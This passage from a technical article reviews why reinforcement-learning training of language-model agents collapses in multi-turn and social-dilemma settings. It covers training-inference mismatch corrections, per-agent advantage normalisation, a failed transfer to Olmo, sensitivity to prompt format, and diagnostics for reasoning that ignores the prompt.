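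One stricter correction combines the capped weights with a rule that discards a whole answer if the two programs disagree too much about it. In the experiments with the matching program, this came close to that program's results. Another stricter correction, in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026), lowers the cap for tokens about which the model is more confident. It gave the best average score on five mathematics tests for all three models tried.

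A developer can detect the problem early by comparing the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens and recording the largest differences as well as the average. The KL divergence between the updated model and its previous version is less reliable. In one of the mathematics runs, it stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

### Failures in other multi-turn training

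Similar collapses occur when models learn to use tools over several turns. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all of which ended when the size of the updates suddenly exploded. Standard fixes failed, and the researchers traced the problem to the mismatch. *Turn-PPO* (2025) also reports sudden collapses with GRPO, but attributes them partly to noisy advantage estimates.

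Conversation can make such problems worse because an unusual token in one turn becomes part of the prompt for the next. *SimpleTIR*, a 2025 method, therefore does not train on any attempt that contains a turn without a usable result. In a social dilemma, this could also exclude games in which only the partner's answer was faulty, so a developer should check which player caused the failure.

Large updates can have another cause when agents have different roles. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained teams of cooperating agents and found that GRPO became unstable when it compared every agent's rewards with the team's average. If an agent's average is three standard deviations from the team's, its squared update is about ten times as large as it should be. Comparing each agent's rewards only with its own average removed most of the spikes in update size. Piche and colleagues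 compare each player's returns only with that player's returns in other games, and a developer training a buyer and a seller together should do the same.

### The failed transfer to Olmo

To see whether their method works on other models, Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on Trust-and-Split. They used the same prompt and settings as for Qwen. All three runs diverged after about 400 updates, when the entropy of the model's choices rose sharply and its answers became malformed.

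If the failure rate were one in four, three failures in a row would happen less than 2 per cent of the time, so this was probably more than bad luck. But Piche and colleagues did not tune the settings for Olmo, so the result does not show that Advantage Alignment cannot work on it. Their successful results therefore all come from the Qwen 2.5 family.

One next step would be to train Olmo with the alignment weight set to zero. If those runs also diverged, the alignment term would not be the main cause, and it would be worth trying a lower learning rate or a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. The trials also have to run long enough, since one that stopped after 300 updates would have missed this failure.

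### Broken and unfamiliar formats

A model that produces malformed answers may still have the skill it was trained for. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to use tools. One model began putting the markers that open a tool call and end a turn in the wrong places, and eventually its answers contained little else. But the model's performance held up relatively well when it was tested with a different format, so it had not lost the underlying skill.

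Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on correct examples made training more stable, but the models then did worse with unfamiliar formats and content. For a social dilemma, the examples would also have to include both cooperative and greedy moves, or they would teach a strategy along with the format.

The requested answer format can affect how an agent plays even when every answer is valid, so Piche and colleagues followed earlier advice to choose one format and keep it. The layout of the instructions can also matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and varied only the layout of these instructions. In their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), two GPT-5.2 agents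 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when the instructions were a plain paragraph and 23.0 per cent when they were a bulleted list. Across models, the largest difference between layouts ranged from 7.7 percentage points for DeepSeek to 77.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Against scripted opponents, the same layout change shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27 points. Playing against a copy of itself probably magnified the effect because each agent reacted to the other's defections. A small change in format can therefore look like a collapse in training. To tell the two apart, a developer can test both the original model and the trained agent in the old and new formats.

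### Runs that look healthy

An agent can also fail while its reward and entropy look stable. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that agents in multi-turn tasks sometimes wrote varied reasoning that had little to do with the problem they were given. Entropy did not reveal this because it measures how much the responses to one prompt vary, not whether responses differ between prompts.

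Their test checks which prompt in the batch makes a given piece of reasoning most probable. If the reasoning ignores the prompts, the test picks the right prompt only by chance, which is 1.6 per cent of the time with 64 prompts. Measures of this kind correlated with final performance at up to 0.39, whereas entropy had a slightly negative correlation.

A training run may fail because attempts at the same problem earn similar rewards. The advantages are then close to zero, so the KL penalty and entropy bonus dominate the update, and neither depends on whether the model solves the problem. Training only on the problems whose rewards varied most between attempts improved performance.

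This remedy would not help a pair of agents that always play greedily in Trust-and-Split, because every game with the same seed gives them the same rewards, so there are no varied games to select. The test could still be useful earlier in training. A simple version is to change only the agent's hand and see whether its message and proposal change too.
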